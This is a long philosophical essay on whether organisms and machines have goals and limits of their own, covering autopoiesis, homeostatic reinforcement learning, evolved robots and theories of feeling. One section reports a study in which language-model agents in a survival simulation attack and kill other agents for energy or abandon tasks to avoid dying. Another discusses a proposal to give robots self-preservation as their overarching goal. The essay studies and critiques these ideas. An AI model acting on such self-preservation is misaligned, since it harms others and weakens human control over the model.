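Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge a weakness in the model. The cell senses food but not its own concentration of A, so it moves towards food in the same way whether it is starving or thriving. It follows its norm blindly and is not adaptive by Di Paolo's definition, because it does not distinguish the tendencies that threaten it from those that don't. They suggest making the cell's movement depend on A as well. Experiments have found that many species of bacteria steer according to the state of their own metabolism.

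### Who calls the upper state alive?

The chemistry determines the threshold, but not which state counts as "living" and which as "dead". The same equation might describe mould in a jar of jam, where the jam's owner would call the upper state spoiled and the lower one clean, and more food for the mould would be a change for the worse. Barandiaran and Egbert do not fully define "living". They suggest that researchers could, to some extent, do without a definition of life and find the boundaries by experiment, for instance by counting a heart rate of zero as death. They also admit that a single autocatalytic reaction is not enough to make a biological individual.

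They can give a stronger answer, because the two stable states differ physically. At 7.57, the cell makes about 40 units of A per unit of time and loses about 33 to the reverse reaction and 8 to decay. At zero, none of these processes occurs. The mould exists only in the upper state, whatever the owner of the jam calls that state. So an observer chooses which process to study, but that choice does not affect the conditions under which the process continues.

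This answer works for the threshold but not for the terminal region. In the equation, a dwindling cell's concentration never reaches zero, and enough food could save the cell at any stage. A cell at a concentration of 0.1 would recover if food jumped to 21. The point of no return therefore depends on a cap on how fast food can increase. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that the cell's membrane might limit how fast food enters, but their equation has no membrane. Real cells may well have such a cap, but the modeller has to add it to the equation, as McShaffrey and Beer had to add a bursting point to their model.

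Barandiaran and Egbert cite a model by Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Fabio Mavelli that goes further. Its simulated cell makes peptides (short chains of amino acids) that change how far its membrane can stretch, so the concentration at which the cell bursts depends partly on what the cell itself produces.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Even if one self-feeding reaction does not make an individual, the way several processes fit together might. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich (2017) develop this idea in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* They start with constraints, which channel a process without being used up by it while it lasts. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The heart and arteries direct the flow of blood and are largely unchanged after a single heartbeat.

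Over a longer time, constraints wear out. Enzymes break down within hours or days, and the cell has to make new ones using other constraints, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. The heart's muscle needs oxygen, which it gets only if the lungs and arteries work, and these need the blood that the heart pumps. A system has closure of constraints if each constraint in a set depends on at least one other for its maintenance and helps to maintain at least one other. Mossio and Bich hold that such a system determines itself, because what it does is among the conditions of its own existence. They take the system's goal to be its own existence, and a part's function to be what the part contributes to that existence.

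Closure explains the earlier verdict about the bacterium with a kill switch. The cell makes the enzyme that cuts up its DNA, so the switch depends on the rest of the cell. But nothing else in the cell depends on the switch, so it lies outside the closed set. The control centre of Britain's electricity grid lacks closure because it does not make its own wires or chips.

The emphasis on production also bears on a dispute about the origins of the theory of autopoiesis. Froese and Stewart (2010), in *Life After Ashby*, agree with Di Paolo that autopoiesis is not enough to distinguish the living from the non-living, and argue that the theory's problems come from Ashby. Maturana and Varela had borrowed his remark that the material of a system is irrelevant. If they also adopted his idea of stability, an autopoietic system would do nothing until something disturbed it. Froese and Stewart's example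 is a robot that repairs itself whenever it is damaged and is otherwise stable.

Bich and Arnellos reply that the two theories describe systems that keep different things constant. Ashby's machines have fixed parts and keep certain variables within limits. A cell's parts are always breaking down or turning into other parts, but the pattern of production that connects them stays constant. A cell is therefore active even when nothing disturbs it. The robot is not autopoietic, because its parts would last if nothing outside damaged them. They add that Maturana mentioned ultrastability only when he described the nervous system, and that the "irrelevant" properties of a component were only those that play no part in the network.

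This seems right about cells, though Maturana's wording encouraged the misunderstanding. In 1970 he called an organism a homeostatic system that keeps its own organisation constant, and Bich and Arnellos call the word "homeostatic" an unfortunate choice. They also concede that the theory remained abstract and left adaptive behaviour and energy use largely unexplored.

Defining survival as keeping a pattern of production constant, rather than a list of variables, helps with two cases that were problems for Ashby's theory. A tadpole that becomes a frog has not died, because its body keeps producing itself even though most of its variables change. A dead mouse's state may be stable, but the mouse has not survived, because it produces nothing.

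Dormant organisms, such as the seeds to which Bernard ascribed latent life, are harder to explain. In 2005 a date palm seed from the ancient fortress of Masada germinated after about 2,000 years. It had hardly been producing itself during that time, and if an organism exists only through its own activity, it is unclear what the seed was while dormant. One can reply that metabolism built the seed, that damage accumulates in it while nothing repairs it, and that it must eventually restart or die. But this reply counts the ability to resume activity as a way of being alive. The homeostat can also resume when someone plugs it back in, so the remaining difference is that the homeostat did not build itself.

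### Flames, hurricanes and self-feeding reactions

A candle flame melts wax, draws the liquid up the wick, vaporises it and heats the vapour until it burns. The matter in the flame changes from moment to moment, and the flame goes out if the process stops. Jonas's description of metabolism fits the flame fairly well. A hurricane also sustains itself. Moist air rises from a warm sea, its moisture condenses and releases heat, and the heated air rises further and draws in more moist air below.

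García-Valdecasas raises three problems for theories that derive purpose from self-production. He argues that autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis, but nobody thinks it has a purpose. Second, closure of constraints does not determine who ultimately benefits. Third, self-organising processes tend to destroy the conditions they depend on because they use up energy as fast as possible. For example, a flame burns through its wax, and a hurricane cools the sea beneath it.

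The point about autocatalysis applies directly to Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, because its whole metabolism is one autocatalytic reaction. They can answer that they meant only to show how a norm can arise, not to model a complete agent. But if a norm arises in the model, it also arises in a beaker containing the same reaction. Defenders of autopoiesis can add that a reaction in a beaker doesn't make its own boundary. This excludes the beaker and probably the flame, but making a boundary is a strange criterion for having a purpose. The membrane helps the cell by keeping useful molecules in, and it is hard to see why a process that can manage without a membrane should lack a goal for that reason.

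Closure of constraints gives a better reason to exclude the flame. The flame is a single pattern of heat and gas, not several parts that maintain each other in different ways, and it did not make the wick. However, the requirement does not settle how many such parts are enough. A hurricane's eye, the wall of cloud around it and the spiralling bands of rain affect one another. They are probably too short-lived and too similar to count as separate constraints, but this is a judgement of degree, whereas Mossio and Bich want to mark a difference in kind.

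The objection about using up resources is less persuasive. Yeast cells are certainly organisms, yet in a vat of grape juice they turn sugar into alcohol until the alcohol kills them. García-Valdecasas is still right that organisms, unlike flames, can limit their use of resources, as a bear does when it stores fat and sleeps through the winter. He favours the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's idea of an autogen, a hypothetical molecular system in which an autocatalytic reaction also produces the pieces of a shell. The pieces assemble around the catalysts and stop the reaction before it exhausts its ingredients. If the shell breaks where fresh ingredients are available, the reaction starts again and builds a new shell.

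In an autogen, two self-organising processes keep each other within bounds, and the whole lasts longer than either could alone. This is a real advance on a flame. But once its shell closes, an autogen is as inert as a dry seed. Someone who doubted that a flame has a purpose could also doubt that an autogen has one, because showing how the shell helps the system last doesn't show that lasting is its goal.

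### Reproduction and self-sacrifice

Organisms do many things that do not serve their own survival. Some salmon die after spawning, for example, and honeybees can die after stinging. Biologists regard these deaths as normal, but they look like disastrous failures if an organism's goal is to maintain itself.

Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno (2011) replied in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* that a self-maintaining system can span more than one generation. Parent and offspring have the same kind of organisation, and the parent's activity produces the offspring's. Reproductive organs then help maintain a larger system, of which each individual is a temporary part. One could treat the bee similarly by taking the colony as the system, since the workers feed the queen, the queen lays the eggs that become workers, and both depend on the hive.

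This reply makes room for the salmon but weakens the claim that the organism draws its own limits. Stinging kills the bee but helps the colony. If the bee and the colony each maintain themselves, there are two norms, and neither cancels the other. These norms need not contradict each other, just as a sale can be good for the buyer and bad for the seller. But if self-production determines goals, the question of what the bee's own goal is has one answer for each self-producing system the bee belongs to. García-Valdecasas was pointing to this difficulty when he complained that closure does not identify the beneficiary. Selected-effect theories have less trouble with the sting, because on those theories its function depends only on which of its effects explain why bees have one.

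### Goals that are not metabolic

People also pursue goals that have no obvious effect on their survival or reproduction, such as playing the violin in tune. Barandiaran and Rama extend the argument from metabolism to how an animal senses and moves. A habit resembles a living thing in that each performance helps preserve it, and it fades if it is never performed. Habits also support one another. A violinist's bowing depends on how she listens, and her listening improves as she plays. Such a network of habits can hold together or fall apart, so it can supply its own norms. An action can fail by these norms even if the violinist's metabolism is working perfectly.

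Barandiaran and Egbert mention that Barandiaran had tried for years to find norms in the activity of the nervous system, because biological norms might not connect closely enough with the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Extending norms to this activity fits persistence in a skill and explains why a person can take a habit seriously as part of who she is. It also answers the common complaint that the approach reduces every goal to staying alive.

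A smoker's habit also sustains itself. Each cigarette makes the next one more likely, and the habit weakens if he stops. By the standard of the habit's own persistence, quitting is a failure, even though it would be better for his lungs. Barandiaran and Rama's framework can represent this as a conflict between two self-maintaining organisations in one man. Saying that he ought to stop requires ranking the two. His body supports the habit and would survive without it, which is a reason to put the body first. But a mountaineer's body also supports her climbing and would be safer without it, and it is much less clear that she ought to stop.

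### From "needed" to "good"

The philosopher David Hume observed that a description of how things are does not entail how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert answer him with an idea from Kant, that norms can come from the conditions that make a thing possible. If the food level stays constant, a cell at concentration 3 needs it to be above about 1.12 to survive. This follows from the cell's chemistry and is true whoever describes the cell, but it is only a fact about what the cell needs if it is to survive. The owner of the jam can use the same kind of fact about her mould to decide how little sugar to leave it.

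A defender of Jonas will say that the organism itself removes the "if". An organism exists only by keeping itself going, so there is no organism apart from this activity that could be indifferent to whether it continues. In *Agency, Shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) objected to a similar move in ethics, where some theorists derive rules of conduct from what it is to be an agent. He argued that even if anything that broke the rules would not be an agent, one could still ask why it matters to be one. Likewise, a cell that stops maintaining itself is no longer a cell, but it does not follow that it ought to have remained one.

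The parallel is imperfect, because a person can ask Enoch's question about herself, while a bacterium cannot wonder whether to go on. But that does not supply the missing reason. A flame cannot wonder either, and when it runs out of wax, most people would say only that it has gone out, not that things have gone badly for it. Anyone who thinks a starving bacterium is different has to point to something it has that the flame lacks. The best candidates so far are parts that maintain one another and behaviour that responds to the state of the bacterium's own metabolism. Both help explain how the bacterium keeps going, but a critic can accept both and still ask why continuing should be good for it.

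## Machines built with essential variables

If an organism's limits follow from how it is organised, engineers might be able to build a machine with limits of its own. Most attempts begin as Ashby's homeostat did, with an internal quantity and a range in which the designer wants it to stay. At that stage the range is the designer's. The argument from self-production suggests that the range could become the machine's own only if leaving it would break the machine, and if the machine repaired itself and, above all, produced its own parts.

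### Robots with swapped sensors

People who wear distorting spectacles for long enough learn to move around in them. Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), looked for the same kind of recovery in simulated robots. A small neural network connected each robot's light sensors to its motors. Each neuron had a permitted range of activity, and its incoming connections changed only while its activity was outside that range.

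Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give the rule for a later version of the model. The connection from neuron i to neuron j changes by

Δw = η · zᵢ · p(zⱼ),

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the firing rates of the two neurons and η is a constant. The function p is zero while zⱼ is in its range. Outside the range, it changes the connection in the direction that tends to bring zⱼ back. This is Ashby's ultrastability in each neuron, except that a rule replaces his table of random numbers.

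Di Paolo used a program to breed the networks over many generations, selecting robots that approached one light after another and also kept their neurons in range. He then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during the breeding. The robots could no longer find lights, and in most cases their neurons also left their ranges and the connections started to change. After a long period of failure, the robots began approaching lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

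No neuron in these robots detects whether a light is near. The robots can recover because they were bred for both tasks at once, so in some of them the neurons stay in range only while the robot is approaching lights. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that only some of the evolved robots have this link. A robot without it could steady its neurons while driving away from every light. They also concede light matters to the robot only because selection made it matter. An animal's food fuels the metabolism that lets it look for more food, whereas the robot gets nothing from a light. A neuron that leaves its range is not harmed, so the range is a trigger, like the homeostat's relay, and not a viability limit.

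### A module that gives the orders

Di Paolo and Iizuka built an agent to show what is wrong with trying to give a machine its own goals by adding a part that chooses them. The agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. It caught circles and avoided diamonds when an outside signal was 0, and did the reverse when the signal was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the outside signal with a circuit of two neurons inside the agent. The circuit oscillated while nothing was in view. When a shape appeared, the circuit settled on a high or low value, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now caught some circles and avoided others, and an observer might have called it capricious.

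In a loose sense it was setting its own goals, but Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the circuit could just as well be in another room, sending its signal by remote control. They conclude that autonomy depends on how a system is organised, and that a designer who treats it as a function to perform replaces a human controller with a module that does the same job.

The remote-control test may wrongly reject goals that are a system's own. A surgeon with advanced enough equipment could perhaps move part of a patient's brain to another room and connect it by radio, and the patient's goals would still be the patient's. Closure of constraints gives a better reason to discount the agent's circuit, because the circuit and the rest of the network would each last just as long without the other, whereas the patient's brain and body maintain each other wherever the parts are.

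Di Paolo and Iizuka's preferred model has no such module. Each neuron has two permitted ranges, one for approaching lights of type A and one for lights of type B, and its connections change only when it is outside both. In one run, they presented the robot with a pair of randomly placed lights 100 times. It went to light B for about 25 presentations, then to light A for about 35, and then switched again. They also restarted the robot from internal states it had reached during the run and varied the positions of the lights. It went to light B almost wherever they put the lights when restarted from its state at presentation 20, but its choice depended on their positions when restarted from its state at presentation 25, when its preference was changing.

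This is closer to how a person settles on a course and later drops it, since the preference comes from the whole loop of network, body and surroundings. Di Paolo and Iizuka still deny that the robot is autonomous, because they chose the ranges somewhat arbitrarily and the ranges never change with experience. Its body and wiring would also stay intact if its activity stopped.

Designers still shape the result when they leave more of the design to artificial evolution. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment in which robots could find a hidden goal by learning whether a light was near it or far from it. When the researchers rewarded only reaching the goal, the robots evolved a fixed habit, such as always turning left, which worked half the time. Robots that learned appeared only after the researchers gave extra credit for approaching the light during the early generations.

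### Reward as the relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. Programmers usually set the reward directly, for example one point for each pellet of food. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives the reward from the state of the body, so that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it meets a physiological need.

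Let H be the level of some internal quantity and H* its set point. The drive D measures how far the level is from the set point, and the reward is the reduction in drive. With squared distance,

D = (H* − H)²

reward = D before − D after.

Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal raises the level by 10. At a level of 80, the meal reduces the drive from 400 to 100, so the reward is 300. At 95, the meal raises the level to 105, which is equally far from the set point, so the reward is zero. At 100, the meal raises the drive from 0 to 100, so the reward is −100. An agent that learns from this reward will stop eating when it has had enough, whereas an agent that gets one point per pellet will keep eating.

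The definition seems to invite a trick, since an agent could starve itself for the pleasure of being fed. Letting the level fall from 100 to 80 costs 400, and restoring it earns 400. But reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the meal comes one step after the fall, the recovery is worth only 360, and the trick loses 40. More generally, if D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the total discounted reward is

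D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives small. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), which extends the method to continuous time, states Keramati and Gutkin's central result that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising discounted drive.

The proof that reward-seeking keeps the agent near its set point works for any value of H*, so a biologist has to supply a value at which the animal can live. If the programmer enters 50 instead of 100, the meal at a level of 80 raises the drive from 900 to 1,600 and earns a reward of −700. Even if the simulated animal dies below 60, the agent will still earn reward by letting its level fall from 80 towards 60, unless the programmer also adds a penalty for dying.

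Later work has made the method more flexible. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over long periods. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, notes that the set point can itself be adjusted, as in allostasis. The question of whether the goal is the system's own then shifts to whatever adjusts the set point, as in Powers's series of loops.

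*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds something more promising. Its agents have "vulnerable" bodies, whose internal state becomes harder to regulate as it worsens. Suppose, for example, that an agent uses 5 units of energy at each step and gathers a tenth of the energy it already has, because weaker agents move more slowly. At 60 units it gathers 6 and gains 1. At 40 it gathers 4 and loses 1, and its losses grow from then on. The point of no return is 50, a number nobody entered, and moving the set point from 100 to 120 would not change it. This limit comes from the agent's dynamics, like the threshold in Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell, though the programmer still wrote those dynamics and the body exists only in a computer.

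### Language models with an energy level

People increasingly use large language models, which learn to predict text, as agents that choose a series of actions. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it gains 50 from a cell with food. Agents can share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and the program removes it. The instructions do not tell the agents to survive.

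In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 never attacked or shared, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Killing the other agent gave the attacker at most about twenty more steps.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. They suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. The opposite reading seems at least as plausible, because GPT-4o's behaviour depended on how the text described the setting. The published figures also fit a sample of only six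 trials per condition, with GPT-4o attacking in five before the sentence was added and in one after. A gap that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, they complied in only a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. However, the agents that entered the poison got only about half as far north as those on the safe path, presumably because they died on the way. An agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure has a reason to hold back even if it cares only about the treasure.

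The instructions also supply much of the vocabulary of survival. They state that each agent can "attack and kill" and will die without energy, give the number of steps it has survived, and request its thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. That is plausible, and it would explain why the models act on a limit that does not affect them. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the agents form real goals or do sophisticated pattern matching.

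*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity within a range. In the simplest task, the model chooses how much to add to a level at each step, and the level also changes at random by a whole number between −5 and 3. The random changes average −1, so the model needs to add about one unit per step to keep the level steady. The model earns a point for each unit it adds. If the level is more than 10 units above or below the target, the model loses ten points for every unit between the level and the target.

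Overeating loses more points than it gains under these rules. If the model adds 20 units when the level is on target, it gains 20 points, but the level is then about 19 units too high and falls by only about one unit per step. Even if the model adds nothing more, it will lose roughly 190 points, then 180, and so on down to 110, for a total of about 1,350.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini for 100 steps in each of ten trials, showing the models the full history of their actions and rewards. The models succeeded to the end in some trials, but in many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong. Across all the tasks, which also included harvesting a renewable resource, they pushed quantities far beyond the useful range, sometimes by ever larger amounts, or repeated a pattern of actions. They did worse when they had two independent levels to regulate,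 and had trouble adding nothing and waiting, which they could do with one level.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation, in which a system pursues one measure without limit. They also suggest that the models may be imitating their own earlier answers. They identified the patterns by reading the logs, so the evidence does not separate the two explanations. Both models are also several generations old. The failures tell us less about ownership than a remark in *BioBlue* that the level could stand for the state of another body, such as a human's. The test would run exactly as before, so keeping the level in range does not make that level the model's own.

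Some engineers want a range of this kind to protect the user's purpose. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply Ashby's viability region to language-model agents that work for thousands of steps and may drift away from their assignment. In their design, the agent's current goal has to stay in the region. A fast loop keeps it there, for instance by repeating the original task to the agent at intervals. If the goal keeps leaving the region, a slower loop revises the region itself, perhaps after consulting a human supervisor. They present this as Ashby's ultrastability, but the second loop in Ashby's homeostat changed the machine's connections and left its limits alone. Revising the limits is sensible for an assistant, because its task can turn out to be badly specified, but an animal that responded to overheating by raising its temperature limit would die.

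### Removal and destruction

When an agent in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation runs out of energy, the program deletes it from the grid. This doesn't change the language model that controlled the agent, which will answer the next request as well as before and may also be controlling the other agent in the trial.

One could reply that the agent is the particular character on the grid, with its energy level and its memory of the last three steps, rather than the model. That character does come to an end, but only because the program has a rule for removing it. If a programmer deleted the rule, the character would carry on with an energy of −5 just as it had with 5. A dog's death at a core temperature of 45 °C doesn't depend on a rule that someone could delete. *BioBlue* has no removal rule, and the run continues to step 100 however far the level strays.

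A good test of whether a limit belongs to the system's own workings is to imagine deleting the rule that sets it. The vulnerable agent passes this test within its simulated world, because it would keep losing energy below 50 even without a rule about 50. A physical robot with a flat battery also passes, because it really does stop. But the robot starts again when someone charges it, whereas a burnt-out motor stays damaged.

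The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want to make this kind of lasting damage central to robot design. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They argue that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the core of the proposal as a robot that can sense danger to its own existence. Its body would be made of soft materials containing sensors, so that a cut or puncture would both harm the robot and affect how it behaves. Separately, Man and Damasio expect such robots to develop something like feelings.

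The important part of the proposal is the connection between damage and control, since ordinary robots can break too. A factory arm with a cracked joint typically continues its programmed movements until it fails. A soft robot that detected a tear and moved away from the cause would be acting to stay within a limit set by its material. An engineer could edit a number to change how readily the robot retreats, but that would not make the material stronger.

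The engineers would still have supplied the goal of self-preservation. That alone need not disqualify it as the robot's own, since natural selection supplied much the same goal to animals. The greater difficulty is that the robot's condition, unlike an animal's, is not precarious. The robot has something to lose, but it does not have to do anything to go on existing, and would keep its shape for years if left on a shelf.

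A more recent framework, set out in *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), is broader and less demanding. It is named after interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, and has four requirements. The machine must estimate its own condition, keep the relevant variables within bounded ranges, track its uncertainty and use it in learning and making decisions, and adjust its subgoals when its condition changes. The variables could include battery charge, heat or strain in the motors, but also a measure of the machine's past prediction errors. A variable qualifies because of its role in control, whatever its physical origin, so a program with no vulnerable parts could in principle meet all four requirements.

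Candia-Rivera proposes to combine the machine's condition with its work by subtraction:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges,

where λ sets how much the machine's condition counts. He suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone cannot ensure that. If a job is worth 60, the strain costs 50 and λ is 1, the machine gains 10 by taking the job. If the designer raises λ to 2, it loses 40 and refuses. For any finite cost there is a job valuable enough to outweigh it, and the designer decides where the balance lies. Candia-Rivera does not claim that such machines would have a stake in the result. He writes that the objectives of embodied AI are "externally imposed by design".

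The table compares the designs by the conditions that a defender of intrinsic purpose would look for.

| Design | Real breakdown | Self-repair | Self-production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Paolo's light-seeking robots | No, leaving the range only changes connections | They recover lost behaviour but do not mend damaged parts | No |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Only in simulation, and only if the body is vulnerable | Not part of the method | No |
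| Masumori and Ikegami's agents | No, the program removes them | No | No |
| *BioBlue* | No, the run continues | No | No |
| Man and Damasio's soft robots | Yes, if someone builds them as proposed | Only if the material can heal | No |
| Candia-Rivera's framework | Possible, but not required | Not required | Not required |

### Machines that would make themselves

None of these designs produces its own parts. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, think engineers should borrow more than feedback from living things. The design principles they recommend include growth by self-assembly from active components and the continuous reconstruction of a system's abilities.

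Their examples show that animals can adapt far more than the robots with swapped sensors. Tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails can learn from what they see, even though the new optic nerves run to the spinal cord rather than the brain. A flatworm's head disintegrates in barium, but the worm then grows a new head that works in barium. A newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around its circumference. If the cells are abnormally large, fewer of them form the ring, and if they are enormous, a single cell bends around to form the tube. In the last two cases, the animal builds the structure as well as regulating it.

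Pezzulo and Levin deliberately define "goal" broadly enough to include even the set point of a simple homeostatic system, which need not know it has a goal. By that definition, most of the machines in the table have goals. But the definition does not distinguish a set point that an engineer entered from one that the system's own construction depends on.

Self-production in a machine would come in degrees. A robot that replaces its own motors with stored spares repairs itself, but somebody else makes the spares. A robot that made its own motors but not its chips would still depend on a chip factory, much as people depend on other organisms for vitamins. It is hard to say how much of itself a machine would have to make before its limits counted as its own, and closure of constraints is only a rough guide.

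Di Paolo and Iizuka think engineers could in principle build such a machine, even though it would have to make itself. In their view, engineers would choose materials and conditions in which a system can form and sustain itself, rather than specify the system. The engineers might still do this for their own benefit, as the designers of the bacterium with a kill switch did. But they could not move the machine's limits by entering a new number. They would have to change what it was made of or how it made itself.

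## Whether having limits of one's own brings feeling or interests

A starving bacterium is approaching a limit that nobody set for it, and a machine that made its own parts might one day do the same. It takes one argument to show that the bacterium feels hunger, even dimly, and another to show that starving is bad for it and that it therefore has an interest in finding food. Most gardeners, for example, think water is good for a tomato plant without thinking the plant enjoys it.

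### Damasio on feeling as a report from the body

Antonio Damasio, who with Kingson Man proposed robots that can sense damage to themselves, holds that feelings indicate how well the body is regulating itself. As *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* summarises his theory, pleasant feelings indicate that the chances of survival and reproduction are improving, and unpleasant ones that they are worsening. Damasio and Damasio (2024) argue in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that consciousness began with feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being. An animal learns from these feelings that it is alive, how it is faring and what it might do next. Once it also has images of its surroundings, it has a point of view.

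Damasio and Damasio argue that feeling requires nerves that map the state of the body, and that it arises because body and nerves mix their signals. Bacteria and plants sense and respond intelligently, but they have no nervous system to represent their own condition, so their regulation is "covert" and not felt.

Most of the evidence concerns this mixing. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, describe the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. About 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. In mammals, about 80 per cent of all its fibres lack myelin, the fatty insulation that lets other nerves send fast, all-or-nothing pulses. Chemicals from the surrounding tissue can reach the bare fibres along their length and change their signals by degrees. Some parts of the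 brain also lack the usual barrier between blood and nerve tissue, including one that detects poisons in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Singer and Damasio suggest that the electric fields of neighbouring fibres also affect one another, but concede that this needs confirming in the nerves that monitor the body.

These findings make it plausible that the brain receives continuous, graded signals about the state of the body, which would help explain why people feel worse as an infection gets worse. They don't show that people always feel such signals. The vagus nerve also carries signals from stretch sensors in the aorta, which help to steady blood pressure from one heartbeat to the next, yet people don't feel their blood pressure. Singer and Damasio say that homeostatic feelings emerge when the body departs significantly from balance, but dangerously high blood pressure is a significant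 departure that can go unnoticed for years.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes similar exchanges between body and brain without mentioning feelings, according to a review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human*. The reviewer considers this an omission and asks what new thing nervous systems brought into the world, if not feeling. The complaint may be fair, but both men can accept the same physiology, so physiology alone does not settle their disagreement.

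*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* tries to close the gap between regulation and feeling by arguing that it is "perverse" to ask why the arousal of feeling doesn't go on without any inner feel. An unfelt feeling is a contradiction, but one can still ask whether the process that regulates hunger has to be a feeling, and the meaning of the word "feeling" can't settle that.

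Singer and Damasio also argue that awareness of feelings is useful, because without it the feelings could not guide an animal's responses. Yet on Damasio's own view, a bacterium steers towards food without any awareness. Feeling might be more useful when needs conflict, as when a thirsty dog can reach water only by crossing a busy road. However, a robot could settle such a conflict by comparing two numbers, as in Candia-Rivera's formula for weighing a machine's condition against its task. Even if dogs use feeling to settle these conflicts, it does not follow that every system that settles them has feelings.

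### Regulation that nobody seems to feel

An oak closes the pores in its leaves during a drought, which keeps its water from running too low. A patient under general anaesthesia still narrows the blood vessels in her skin when she gets cold, though usually only after her core has cooled by two or three degrees, and she remembers nothing afterwards. People in a vegetative state after a brain injury show no sign of awareness, but they still wake and sleep, and their brainstems often still regulate breathing and blood pressure.

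None of these cases proves that feeling is absent. Brain scans have shown that some patients who seemed unresponsive could follow instructions, such as imagining a game of tennis. The psychologist Arthur Reber thinks that even single cells are conscious. Damasio and Damasio reject his view because they find nothing in a cell that could produce an explicit representation of its state. Still, anyone who infers feeling from regulation alone has to attribute it to oaks and to the anaesthetised patient's blood vessels, where there is no other evidence of it.

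The vegetative patients are a harder case for Damasio than the oak, because they have nervous systems. Singer and Damasio trace the first map of the internal organs to a cluster of cells in the brainstem, and they regard consciousness as rooted in such lower structures rather than in the cortex. If a working map there were enough for feeling, many vegetative patients would feel hunger or pain. They may, and that would matter a great deal to the people who care for them. If they feel nothing, the theory needs a further condition for feeling.

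### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, by which he means the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. The oak is not a counterexample, since on this view it could be alive without being conscious. Seth leaves open what distinguishes the living things that are conscious from those that are not.

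His argument starts with the theory of perception he favours, in which the brain continually predicts the signals it will receive and uses the errors to improve its guess about what is causing them. When the signals come from inside the body, the brain needs to control their causes more than it needs to identify them. A prediction can then work as a set point. The brain in effect predicts a healthy level of some quantity and reduces the error by changing the body instead of the prediction.

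Seth thinks this explains why we see objects laid out in space but feel emotions as good or bad. Vision serves mainly to discover what is around us, while emotions serve mainly to control the body's condition. His account tries to explain what experience is like, rather than only reporting that feeling and regulation are correlated. But the research on body temperature found separate loops with their own thresholds and no stored value of 37 °C. Seth could call each threshold a prediction, but that would add little to calling it a threshold.

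Seth extends the argument to single cells. Neurons also have to keep themselves alive, and there is evidence that some fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, which would make their signalling part of their upkeep. Living cells produce their own components and boundaries, and Seth connects this self-production with prediction in the brain through the free energy principle, though he acknowledges that the principle's larger claims remain disputed. He concludes that one can't cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is made of.

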